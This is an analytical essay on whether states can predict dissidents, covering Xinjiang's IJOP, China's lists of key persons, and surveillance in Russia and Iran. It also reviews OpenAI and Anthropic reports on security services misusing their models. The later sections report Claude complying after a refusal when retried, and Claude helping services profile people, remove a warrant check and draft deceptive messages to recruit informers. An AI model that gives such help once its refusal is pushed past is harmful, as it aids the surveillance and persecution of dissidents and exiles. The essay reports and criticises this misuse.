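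Researchers have tried to predict individuals more directly by building "digital twins", language models given a large amount of information about one person so that they answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises the more favourable results. Twins based on long interviews and surveys matched people's answers 86 percent as well as the people matched their own when asked again. In another project, which collected more than 500 answers from each participant, twins predicted answers they had not been given with about 72 percent accuracy, but reproduced only about half of the patterns found in behavioural experiments.

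Other results are much weaker. In the large comparison reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The twins did only slightly better than a model that knew nothing about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' predictions of personality questionnaire answers were often close to the population average.

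These findings are more consistent than they seem. When opponents are rare, software that never flags anyone is almost always right, and a twin can likewise score well by always giving the most common answer. But police looking for a future organiser need to know how one person differs from her neighbours, and the twins were weakest at that.

The twins also predicted answers to questionnaires and behaviour in low-risk experiments. Whether someone joins a banned protest depends partly on who else goes, and people may not know in advance how many others would have to go before they would join.

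A direct test would have a model use what people had written before a wave of protest to rank them by how likely they were to take part or organise. Researchers would then compare the ranking with what each person did, including those who stayed at home. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because they rarely have people's private messages or a reliable list of participants. A government could have the messages, but it would probably use its own arrest records as the list, with the same distortions as in Chicago and Pasco. It would also have little reason to publish the result.

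## Police data systems in China, Russia and Iran

Governments do not publish tests of this kind, so the evidence on police databases in China, Russia and Iran comes mostly from leaked files, purchasing records and accounts from people police have stopped. The evidence that police can recognise people they have already listed is much stronger than the evidence that they can find people nobody suspects yet.

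### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Riots in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009. Officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify separatists and religious extremists, according to engineers who then worked for the regional government and were interviewed for *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation. The regional government began to merge data from banks, railways and phone companies, and officials demanded complete information on suspicious people and their relatives going back three generations.

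In 2016 a Chinese state-owned military contractor announced that it would build a programme to flag unusual behaviour and predict terrorism. The programme became the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The most detailed account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officers carried on their phones and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it.

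Officers used the app to enter a person's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives, and religious and political status. They also noted whether the person used any of 51 "suspicious" network tools, including WhatsApp, or belonged to one of 36 problematic "person types". Cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up nearby phones added records of people's movements. The system also tracked electricity use and visits to petrol stations.

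When the system flagged something unusual, it sent an officer an "investigative mission". Triggers included using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal, staying abroad too long and leaving one's registered area without permission. Most of these had no clear connection with terrorism. Supervisors could also check on the officers, because the app logged their location and scored how well they completed their tasks.

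Experts disagree about how much artificial intelligence the platform used. James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese government documents, has described it as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgment. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to follow simple rules, such as requiring an officer to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. This finding deserves more weight because it is based on the software itself, but the researchers saw only the app and not the central system.

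In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of secret Chinese documents. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives most of the breakdown of that total.

| What followed | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training" camp | 15,683 | 64.2% |
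| No detention for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| Everyone else | 419 | 1.7% |

Officers checked the names but cleared almost nobody. They detained 87 percent of the people named, not counting the 5,508. According to ICIJ, officials were instructed in the documents to detain people unless they could rule out the suspicion, and police did not detain some people only because they could not find them or because they were students or officials who were "difficult to handle". At that rate of detention, the camps would have taken in about 800,000 people in a year, which fits estimates of up to a million detainees.

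Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged. One woman had received four calls from her sister's foreign number. Others had repeatedly switched off their phones, and one man had studied the Quran in the 1980s. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in only about 10 percent of cases, and they alleged no violence in those cases. Four in five of the people in that 10 percent were there because of a relative. If the aim was to find terrorists, the platform's precision was at most about 10 percent by the authorities' own account.

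An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had made things worse. Officers detained drunkards, people they thought lazy and people who argued in the neighbourhood, and accused them of extremism. They also had far more checks than they could do properly. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes they filled in the form and left. Software had made it easy to collect information and produce names, but tired officials still had to judge each case, and they went from detaining nearly everyone to clearing nearly everyone.

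The platform found people whom nobody had suspected, but only by treating common habits as suspicious. It could be useful to the government even when it flagged the wrong people. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness helped the system spread fear, because people could not know when they were safe.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabricated. It also said that Xinjiang had had no terrorist incident for three years, and credited its "preventative measures". Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that the software worked, because detaining as many as one in 13 Turkic Muslims would disrupt almost any group, regardless of who was on the list.

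The system still appears to be in use. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by C4ADS, an American research group that works from public records, describes it in the present tense. C4ADS also found a 2024 contract under which facial recognition equipment would track students' movements, meals and curfew in real time at a vocational school in Xinjiang. Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026) found that police in Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong were also buying AI systems that identify people by their physical features. The purchasing records do not show how well the equipment works.

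### Key persons and petitioners

Elsewhere in China, police rely more on lists of people they already know. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimated the size of these lists from Chinese county yearbooks and explained them to Behuniak (2024) in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"*.

China's police keep a list called Key Populations, which has about five million people on it. Most are drug users or people released from prison in the past five years, and only about 3 percent count as political threats. A second list, Key Individuals, is larger and more political. Local officials choose the people on it, who include army veterans, members of banned religious groups such as Falun Gong, and frequent petitioners. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that the two lists together cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, or slightly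 under 1 percent of the population.

Petitioners take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, often in Beijing. Local officials try to stop them from getting there because the complaints are embarrassing. When the national database records a Key Individual's movements, it alerts the police where that person is.

The Yang family, farmers in Jiangsu province, have been trying to keep their land since 2009. Kang reports that they have tried to go to Beijing about 20 times in recent years, and that masked men seized them each time, often before they had left. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. Zhang Yuqiao, a petitioner in his seventies from Shandong, paid in cash, bought train tickets to false destinations and turned off his phone. Whenever he turned it off, officers came to his house to check that he was still there.

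These details about Zhang come from *An Invisible Cage*, a 2022 *New York Times* investigation based on police purchasing documents and reprinted in the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser*. More than 100 of the documents concerned lists of key persons. One company's software let police set their own alarms, for example when four people with a history of protest entered the same park. In 2022 police in Tianjin, near Beijing, bought a system from the camera maker Hikvision that scored petitioners on how likely they were to travel to the capital. A person's score rose if they had low social status or had been through a major tragedy.

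Predicting which petitioners will travel is much easier than finding future dissidents. Suppose that one in five petitioners on a list tries to reach Beijing in a given year, and that software correctly classifies 90 percent of those who try and 90 percent of those who don't. Of 1,000 petitioners, it would flag 180 of the 200 who try and 80 of the 800 who don't, so 69 percent of the alerts would be correct. If the same software searched a population in which one person in 10,000 was an opponent, only about one alert in 1,100 would be correct. Police also find out fairly soon whether a petitioner has bought a ticket, so they can correct the software.

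Pei argues that the Chinese system relies mainly on labour and organisation, not technology. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Pei estimates that China has 9.8 to 15.4 million informers, or about one for every 90 to 140 people. This nominal ratio is close to the Stasi's by the archive's count, but some 60 percent of the Chinese informers apparently report nothing, and officials pass on only about a quarter of what the others supply.

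Pei estimates that China's domestic secret police have only 60,000 to 100,000 officers, about as many as the Stasi had for a population 85 times smaller. A separate ministry watches people with foreign connections. The Communist Party needs so few secret police because it shares the work among ordinary police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees. This also prevents any one agency from becoming powerful enough to threaten the Party.

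Pei may underestimate the technology, since much of his evidence comes from local yearbooks, which contain little about how the software works. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, which suggests machines were already replacing some of the labour before 2020. But there is still no obvious substitute for the people in Pei's account who watch a listed person's front door.

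Chinese police have long wanted to go beyond their lists. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) describes "Police Cloud" systems that police designed to track and predict the activities of activists and people with "extreme thoughts". *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reports research on a Chinese company that struggled to develop such technology while American restrictions were in place.

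### Moscow's metro cameras and *Glukhin v. Russia*

Cameras in the Moscow metro compare passengers' faces with a police watch list and alert officers at the station when they find a match. Police have used this system to detain activists on their way to protests. OVD-Info, a Russian group that records political arrests, documented many such cases after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, including dozens on one public holiday that June. Officers typically held people for a few hours and warned some against protesting. The practice resembles the KGB's warning talks, but the police no longer need an informer to locate someone.

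The cameras can also help police identify someone they don't know. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram. A week after his protest, they detained him in a metro station. Glukhin said officers told him the cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

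Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. The government had not denied using facial recognition, and Russian law set hardly any limits on it. The judges gave weight to how minor the offence was, since Glukhin had protested alone and endangered nobody. As Anastasopoulos and Lian note, Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, but the court could still rule because the case concerned earlier events, and the judgment sets a precedent for the remaining member states. The ruling has had little effect in Russia, which no longer carries out the court's judgments.

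Police in the rest of Russia have much less access to AI surveillance. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million video cameras, or roughly a million, were connected to AI by May 2026.

The Russian security service, the FSB, has also tried to find opponents it did not already know about. It commissioned a system called Pauk ("Spider") to combine Russian and foreign media with the FSB's own files. The system was meant to identify activists and opposition figures and forecast protest moods at an early stage. The Insider reports that the contractor, a Kazan company that owed its state contracts to ties with former senior officials, could not make it work. The FSB suspended the project, and duty officers went on writing their daily summaries with older tools. Corruption and poor engineering seem to have stopped Pauk before anyone could test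 its forecasts.

### Iran's cameras and the dress code

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair. After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, the government turned to cameras to enforce the law. The Insider describes a network that identifies women with uncovered heads in cars, shopping centres and streets by comparing them with the national biometric database. The system can then issue a fine, block a bank account or send a court summons without direct police involvement. Police also introduced Nazer, an app that lets approved members of the public report a car's number plate.

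Iran's system for enforcing the hijab law automates more of the work, from collecting information to punishing the person, than any other system in the three countries. Its task is also unusually simple, because uncovered hair is visible and the police do not have to guess what a woman thinks or will do next. They do not need a list of suspects either, because the database covers the whole population. But the cameras would miss a woman who covers her hair and keeps her views to herself, even if she were an organiser.

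Even with cameras used for this simple task, women kept appearing in public with their hair uncovered, Anastasopoulos and Lian report. Kuran's threshold argument may explain why. Each uncovered woman in the street makes it easier for the next one, while only the recipient sees a text message about a fine. But nobody outside the government can say how many more women would have gone uncovered without the cameras.

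### Health codes and the White Paper protests

During the covid pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones, which determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan turned the codes red for customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings, who had planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. The city's disciplinary authorities later admitted that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials.

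The officials acted on a list of known depositors, without predicting anything, and the codes let them do so quickly. The method worked for only a few weeks. On 10 July more than a thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou, and men in plain clothes beat some of them. The next day regulators announced that they would start repaying people with smaller deposits.

That October a man hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge calling for an end to lockdowns and to Xi Jinping's rule. Security in the capital was at its tightest because a Communist Party congress was days away. The police detained him at once, but they had not stopped him from reaching the bridge with his banners, and photographs of the banners spread abroad.

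A month later a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that covid barriers had delayed the rescue, and residents marched in the city where the government had built the IJOP. Protests then spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper so that there was no text to censor. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its covid restrictions, which economic strain had also made hard to sustain.

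The surveillance system was more useful to the police after the marches. Participants in Beijing said officers had called to ask why their phones had been near a protest site, and the police detained or pressured some of them. Chinese companies now offer software that might react sooner. The Insider describes cameras that send an alert when someone unfolds a banner or when people gather in an unusual place, but gives no evidence of how often these alerts are right. Even accurate alerts would come after a protest had begun.

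### Iran, January 2026

In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. Security forces fired live ammunition at the crowds, and the government also used foreign Shia militias. Estimates of the dead vary widely, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. They attribute the government's survival to this violence rather than to technology. The government continued to rely on cameras afterward, and The Insider described the dress-code system as still operating in mid-2026.

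### Did prediction fail?

Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly use the Chinese and Iranian protests as evidence that AI can't give rulers seamless control. The protests are weaker evidence on whether software can identify future dissidents, because the governments had hardly used it for that. Zhengzhou's officials worked from a list, and Iran used cameras to detect uncovered hair. The IJOP came closest to identifying future dissidents, but it mainly targeted Turkic Muslims, while most of the marchers in Urumqi in 2022 were from China's Han majority.

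The evidence is also one-sided, because outsiders rarely learn of protests that police prevented. The Yangs' journeys became known largely because a daughter living in Japan could speak to a reporter. Thousands of similar interceptions may have kept local grievances from becoming national ones.

Pei attributes the Communist Party's survival since 1989 only partly to surveillance, because a booming economy left it with fewer enemies. He thinks the system works relatively well while few people are on its lists, but could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population turned to protest. Local governments, which pay for about 85 percent of domestic security, may also struggle to maintain the equipment if the economy stagnates. Pei thinks the party could then still resort to harsher methods.

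The record therefore fits better with the view that these governments never depended on predicting which strangers would become dissidents to stay in power. Watching known people probably matters more, because it makes it harder for experienced critics to meet and lead others. When grievances brought out large crowds, China's government gave way on covid restrictions and quietly detained people afterwards. Iran's government shot protesters, which still required thousands of people willing to fire.

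## Language models in security services, 2025 and 2026

Leaked files and purchasing records show what police wanted from their systems, but rarely what an officer typed into one on a particular day. When a security officer uses OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the requests reach the company's computers, where staff who suspect misuse can examine them. Since 2025 both companies have published accounts of state-linked users whom they found and banned.

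Two reports contain most of the evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) has a chapter on surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the work of one user connected with Chinese law enforcement. Leaked documents from two Chinese companies, Geedge Networks and GoLaxy, add evidence on what vendors are building. The table matches the main cases to the steps of the work.

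| Case | Source | Step that AI eased or might ease | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-affairs desk, China | Anthropic | Reading | In regular use |
| Ten citizens marked for "control", China | Anthropic | Judging and deciding | Guidance written, use unknown |
| Social media analysis and spying tools, Iran | Anthropic | Collecting and reading | In use |
| National interception platform, Mali | Anthropic | Collecting and reading | Deployed |
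| "Cyber special operations", China | OpenAI | Acting | In use, mostly with human labour |
| Profiles of "harmful" people, Geedge | Benson and Goldstein | Judging | Research |

### What the companies can see

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) stress in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* that each company sees only its own users. They are researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying on activists. According to a summary of their commentary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they also point out that Anthropic's evidence covers a short period and that some of its attributions are uncertain. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so the cases are not evidence of how common such work is.

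The companies' interests also influence what they publish. OpenAI describes its mission as building "democratic AI", which it contrasts with China's autocratic version. In June 2026 it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about accounts that probably came from China, and it has a large commercial stake in those debates. A company also has little reason to publicise a case in which one of its own government customers was at fault. Anthropic supplies the American government, and the state services in its surveillance chapter are those of China, Iran and Mali.

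OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are still valuable. OpenAI gives hashtags and account names that outsiders can look up. Anthropic admits that its safeguards failed several times, though it had no commercial reason to do so.

### One office in place of many teams

Anthropic banned a group of accounts that it believes belonged to a Chinese intelligence operation on religious affairs. One operator ran four streams of work at once. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages, then put the results into internal templates in Chinese. The templates covered a target's activities relating to China, any scandals, and the *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a party term for leverage over someone. The operator also gathered birth dates, immigration dates, social media names and the floor plans of religious buildings.

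The targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and Falun Gong. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) also names two Tibetan advocacy groups as targets, the International Campaign for Tibet and Students for a Free Tibet. Some targets were private citizens, and one taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

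Anthropic writes in the chapter's introduction that this work once occupied many teams of analysts and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. The detailed account describes only one operator doing a team's work, and Anthropic does not explain how it knows the size of the earlier workforce. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

The word "investigation" may also overstate the work. If the office produced 2,000 a month, it would finish about 100 every working day, and a single operator would have less than five minutes for each. That is enough time to glance at a document, but not to check whether a scandal in it really happened. An OPK, the Stasi's check on an early suspicion, drew on employers, the police and informers who knew the person. The Chinese desk compiled what was already online or in its own sources, so its files would contain much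 less about someone who rarely appears in public than about a cardinal.

Another Chinese operation, probably a contractor with government clients, used Claude to turn foreign news into briefings for officials. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity and replaced unwelcome terms, for example changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities". The system handled 15 to 30 or more articles a day. One person could read that many, so the system mainly saved time on translating, rewriting and formatting.

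A local state security bureau wrote an internal manual on using AI for its daily reports, so that colleagues could repeat the work. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described ChatGPT users with apparent links to the Chinese government as individuals, and reported no sign of large-scale adoption by their institutions. The two companies have different users, so the difference in their findings may not reflect a real change. But the manual is good evidence that at least one bureau had made this use of AI official.

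### Ten names for "control"

The user of an account connected with a Chinese police academy asked Claude to process material for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for preventing unrest. Anthropic calls the user a student in one place and an academic in another. Claude refused at first, but after the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and assigned them to categories of "control". The categories covered people to stop before they could petition higher authorities, people to summon for a "talk", the state's term for coercive questioning, and people whose movements and messages the police should watch closely.

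Police in China used all of these measures before they had language models, and the summons closely resembles the KGB's profilaktika, or warning talk. The difference is that a single request produced the decisions, whereas a KGB officer who sorted people this way had read their files.

The names in this case probably came from material the user supplied, in which case Claude sorted people whom the police already knew. Anthropic does not report that any officer acted on the guidance, and if the user was a student, the work may have been an exercise. The case is strong evidence that a commercial model could be made to do this work, but it does little to show that police rely on one.

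Anthropic links two other operations to the same campaign. A city's cyber police unit had Claude query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents, including the posts of a well-known dissident abroad. The state security bureau with the manual asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three, because officers collect such details before sending people to a place. Pundyk and colleagues note that the report gives no evidence that such reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

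Chinese officials have also tried to get warnings about people's movements. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and alert officers when certain people were about to arrive, much as the database of petitioners alerts police when one of them buys a train ticket. The proposal did not define "high-risk", and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the tool.

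### Recruiting informers in a foreign language

The KGB and the Stasi both lacked informers close to the people they most wanted to understand. One Chinese operation used Claude to recruit such informers. It targeted Uyghurs in Syria, including fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army and whom China regards as terrorists.

The operator used separate software to copy conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped match identities across platforms and profile people who might be open to an approach because of money troubles, separation from their families or disillusionment. The operator then contacted some of them and offered payment for reports on the armed units. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and played the part of an Arabic-speaking expert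 who checked whether the deception was convincing.

Anthropic describes several days of such conversations but no successful recruitment. The operation still depended on police in China, because the operator looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang and only the Chinese authorities could put pressure on those relatives.

Many countries' intelligence services would try to recruit sources inside foreign armed groups, so this part of the work is not in itself repression of dissent. But the same operator also watched Uyghur journalists in exile and planned to use fake accounts to mass-report their posts. Anthropic found the plan but does not say that anyone carried it out.

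A service that can use this method abroad can also use it at home. An officer who runs a dozen informers spends much of the week talking with them and writing reports, and a model could draft both the messages and the reports. A model could not overhear talk in a factory canteen, but many people now say in group chats what an informer would once have overheard there.

### Iran's case files

Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two Iranian units, both of which it linked with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit had seven departments, as well as offices across the provinces. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, or about 25 each working day. That is roughly one in 14,000 of the country's some 90 million people.

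This unit used 155,216 tweets to analyze who was connected with whom, and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Reading the tweets at ten seconds each would take one person about 430 hours, or 11 working weeks. A security agency could have assigned staff to do that for one project, but probably not every month for many projects. The accounts were already posting in public, so the analysis picked out the visible critics who seemed to matter most rather than uncovering hidden opponents. Nobody outside the unit can say whether it chose well.

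The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. It built a tool to identify users of messaging apps, another that linked telephone numbers to names, and a browser extension that looked like a calendar of prayer times but collected people's identities from social networks.

Both units entered their findings in a central system called Arman. Each file had fields for the person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab headed "action". The Stasi kept the same kinds of information on separate cards in separate buildings. A shared system makes it much easier for an officer in one province to find out what colleagues elsewhere know. Claude helped one unit build a new front end for Arman and the other write software that supplied it with data. Officials had designed the system themselves and presumably decided what went under "action".

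### Mali's 25 million SIM cards

In Mali, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, covers all three of the country's mobile networks and roughly 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards, match people against the national biometric register and sound an alert when someone on a watch list enters a marked area.

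Two of the platform's functions can identify people the service doesn't already know. It flags anyone who uses encryption or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet traffic, much as police in Xinjiang treated WhatsApp as suspicious. It also infers when people may be holding secret meetings. Repression in Guatemala worked best when organisers were still meeting in private. Anthropic does not describe how the inference works or how often it is right. If it wrongly flagged one SIM card in 10,000 on a given day, officers would receive 2,500 false alerts that day.

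Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain certain surveillance records. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the component that writes an intelligence file on any telephone number. An officer could then request a file on anyone without giving a legal reason, and the system would keep the data indefinitely. This removes a limit that had little to do with labour. It may also create a problem for the government, because officers could also look up a rival, a creditor or a minister.

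Building such a platform would normally take a team of engineers or a foreign supplier such as Geedge, which has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Hussain and Vincent expected chatbots to be most useful to states with little technical capacity, and Mali is the clearest example so far. Even so, the consultant had to know what to ask for, and the state had to give the platform access to the networks. A private hacker with the same software could not have recorded calls without that access.

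### "Cyber special operations" and Zersetzung

The user OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the reports, 300 operators worked on the campaign in the user's province, and other provinces had similar teams. Teams of 300 in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China would total 9,300 operators, but OpenAI concludes only that there were at least hundreds. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the effort "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

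The user referred to more than 100 tactics. Many would have been familiar to officers who planned Zersetzung, the Stasi's covert disruption of people's lives:

- Police might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. The Stasi similarly arranged failures at work.
- Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and spread the pictures as if local people had put them up.
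- Operators stirred up tension within dissident communities and linked three exiles to a sex scandal through invented stories.
- Operators created dozens of accounts that imitated the dissident Hui Bo, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. The Stasi had misused Wolfgang Templin's name in a similar way.

In the most elaborate example, in August 2023, operators made a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for the activist Jie Lijian and posted them widely to convince people that he had died. Voice of America's Chinese service reported on the false obituaries that October, which supports the user's account.

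Some of this was preventive. Operators created accounts on the social network Bluesky in the names of leading dissidents who had not yet started using it. In another case, the user described how a young woman in China was arrested and questioned on suspicion of posting one tweet in support of Taiwan.

The two campaigns differ most in how much officers had to know about their targets. The Stasi designed its Pankow operation for one parish, while the Chinese operators mostly used standard tactics on many people, and most of their posts drew little attention. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 percent) received over 300 shares or comments. A false obituary can still hurt the person it names and their family, even if few people see it.

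Unlike Zersetzung, online harassment is partly visible from the start. Exiles generally know who is behind it, so it can deter others as well.

AI's contribution is less clear. The user's reports mention using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and describe teams experimenting with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the posts it found did not appear to come from its own models. The false obituary appeared well before either Chinese model existed. The disclosure is better evidence of a large human workforce than of automation.

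The user's claims of success deserve particular caution because they were made in reports to superiors, and officials have reason to make their results look good. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Hui Bo's X account was restricted in late November 2025, as the user had claimed, but he was still using it. Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, was also still using his account, another target in Anthropic's report.

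AI could make this kind of harassment much more like Zersetzung. The slowest part of the Stasi's work was learning enough about each person to find a weak point, and the religious-affairs desk already had Claude look for "grab handles". A service that combined such files with automated messages could write a different plan for each of thousands of people. GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military bodies, appears to have had something similar in mind. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson published an archive of the company's files. They say the files show that GoLaxy builds profiles of people from their social media data, then uses the profiles to engage and manipulate them through AI personas that adapt to each person. Companies tend to exaggerate in such documents, and the evidence that GoLaxy's personas change anyone's mind is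 much weaker than the evidence that it builds the profiles.

### Prediction and the shortage of chips

Geedge's research on profiling "harmful" people comes closest to finding future dissidents. Using language models on so much intercepted data would take a lot of computing power. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most powerful GPUs to China. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, such as the A800, and a year later the United States banned those as well. In the latest available part of the leak, from 2024, Geedge's researchers discuss "GPU limitations". Afterwards they moved towards knowledge graphs and looked for more efficient ways to adapt models on the A800s they already had.

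A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links. One entry might connect a phone to its owner, and another the owner to an address where a known activist lives. Searching it takes far less computing than having a language model read everything. But a search can follow only the kinds of link that someone has defined, a weakness it shares with the Stasi's notched cards.

Benson and Goldstein conclude that the export controls slowed Geedge down, and they argue for stricter ones. The timing supports their conclusion, and the researchers mentioned the chip shortage. But engineers also choose knowledge graphs because their results are easier to check. The leak does not show how good Geedge's predictions would have been with more chips, and more chips would not have supplied accurate examples of people who went on to organise.

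The controls have since weakened. The United States approved sales of some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, to vetted Chinese customers, who quickly placed large orders. The Chinese government blocked those orders. Benson and Goldstein think it did so to speed up the development of Chinese chips and to gain leverage over access to the best Western ones. They see the controls mainly as a way to delay Chinese surveillance and do not expect them to stop it permanently.

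Chip shortages mostly protect people whom security services have not yet noticed. If Pei's estimate of the size of China's police lists is right, reading the messages of the people on them would take about a hundredth of the computing needed to read everyone's. Running a trained model on a few thousand files also takes far less computing than training a new one. A service with few chips would therefore do best to concentrate on people it already suspects.

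### Who the targets were

Almost all the operations that Anthropic disclosed targeted groups that the same governments had pursued for years, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong, Hong Kong democrats and Iranian exiles. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the news site Axios that the services involved were "effectively automating parts of the job" and that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target (Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

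Klein has seen more of the raw evidence than any outsider, and his view fits the record of police databases in China and Russia. However, the cases that AI companies find may be weighted towards well-known targets. An investigator will quickly notice someone who asks for a file on Falun Gong, but could mistake a request to sort 10,000 ordinary posts by mood for market research.

When surveillance takes less work, security services can also extend it to a group's ordinary members. Suppose an exile organisation has five leaders and 2,000 ordinary members. A service that can compile 20 files a month will cover the leaders and a few people close to them. One that can compile 2,000 will soon have a file on every member, including a student who went to one meeting. The cases of the ten private citizens and the college teacher are early signs of this, as is another Iranian user's analysis of the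 connections of a private Telegram group with 244 members.

Some cases do involve strangers. A commercial platform that Anthropic links to the surveillance company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace used Claude to read social media posts from Iran and the Persian Gulf in batches of about 25. Claude estimated each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, when the platform was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. An S2T brochure that journalists obtained in 2023 described similar capabilities, which supports Anthropic's attribution.

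Another Iranian user, whom Anthropic does not tie to a particular agency, took a simpler approach and built websites that seemed to offer tools for getting around censorship. They were meant to deliver malware only to visitors in Iran. Police have long used this method, which gets people who want something forbidden to identify themselves. It requires no prediction, and Claude helped only by writing the pages and programs.

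### Refusals

The models refused some of the worst requests. ChatGPT would not help the Chinese user plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. Claude refused to help the operator in Syria with covert interrogation or with creating large numbers of fake people, and it refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. ChatGPT returned only public information when Chinese users asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia and who paid for a critical account on X.

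Elsewhere the safeguards failed. Claude helped the state security bureau over many sessions without refusing, and it eventually complied in the case of the ten citizens. It also built much of the Iranian units' surveillance software. Claude often accepted requests that looked like engineering work, as ChatGPT did in Hussain and Vincent's test, since code that links phone numbers to names could belong to a delivery company.

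Pundyk and colleagues recommend that companies stop relying on obvious words and look for combinations of activities. A user who monitors social media, locates people, looks for their vulnerabilities and infers their politics is probably doing a security service's work, even if each step seems harmless. This should catch more cases, but some journalists and human rights investigators do nearly the same things when they track war criminals.

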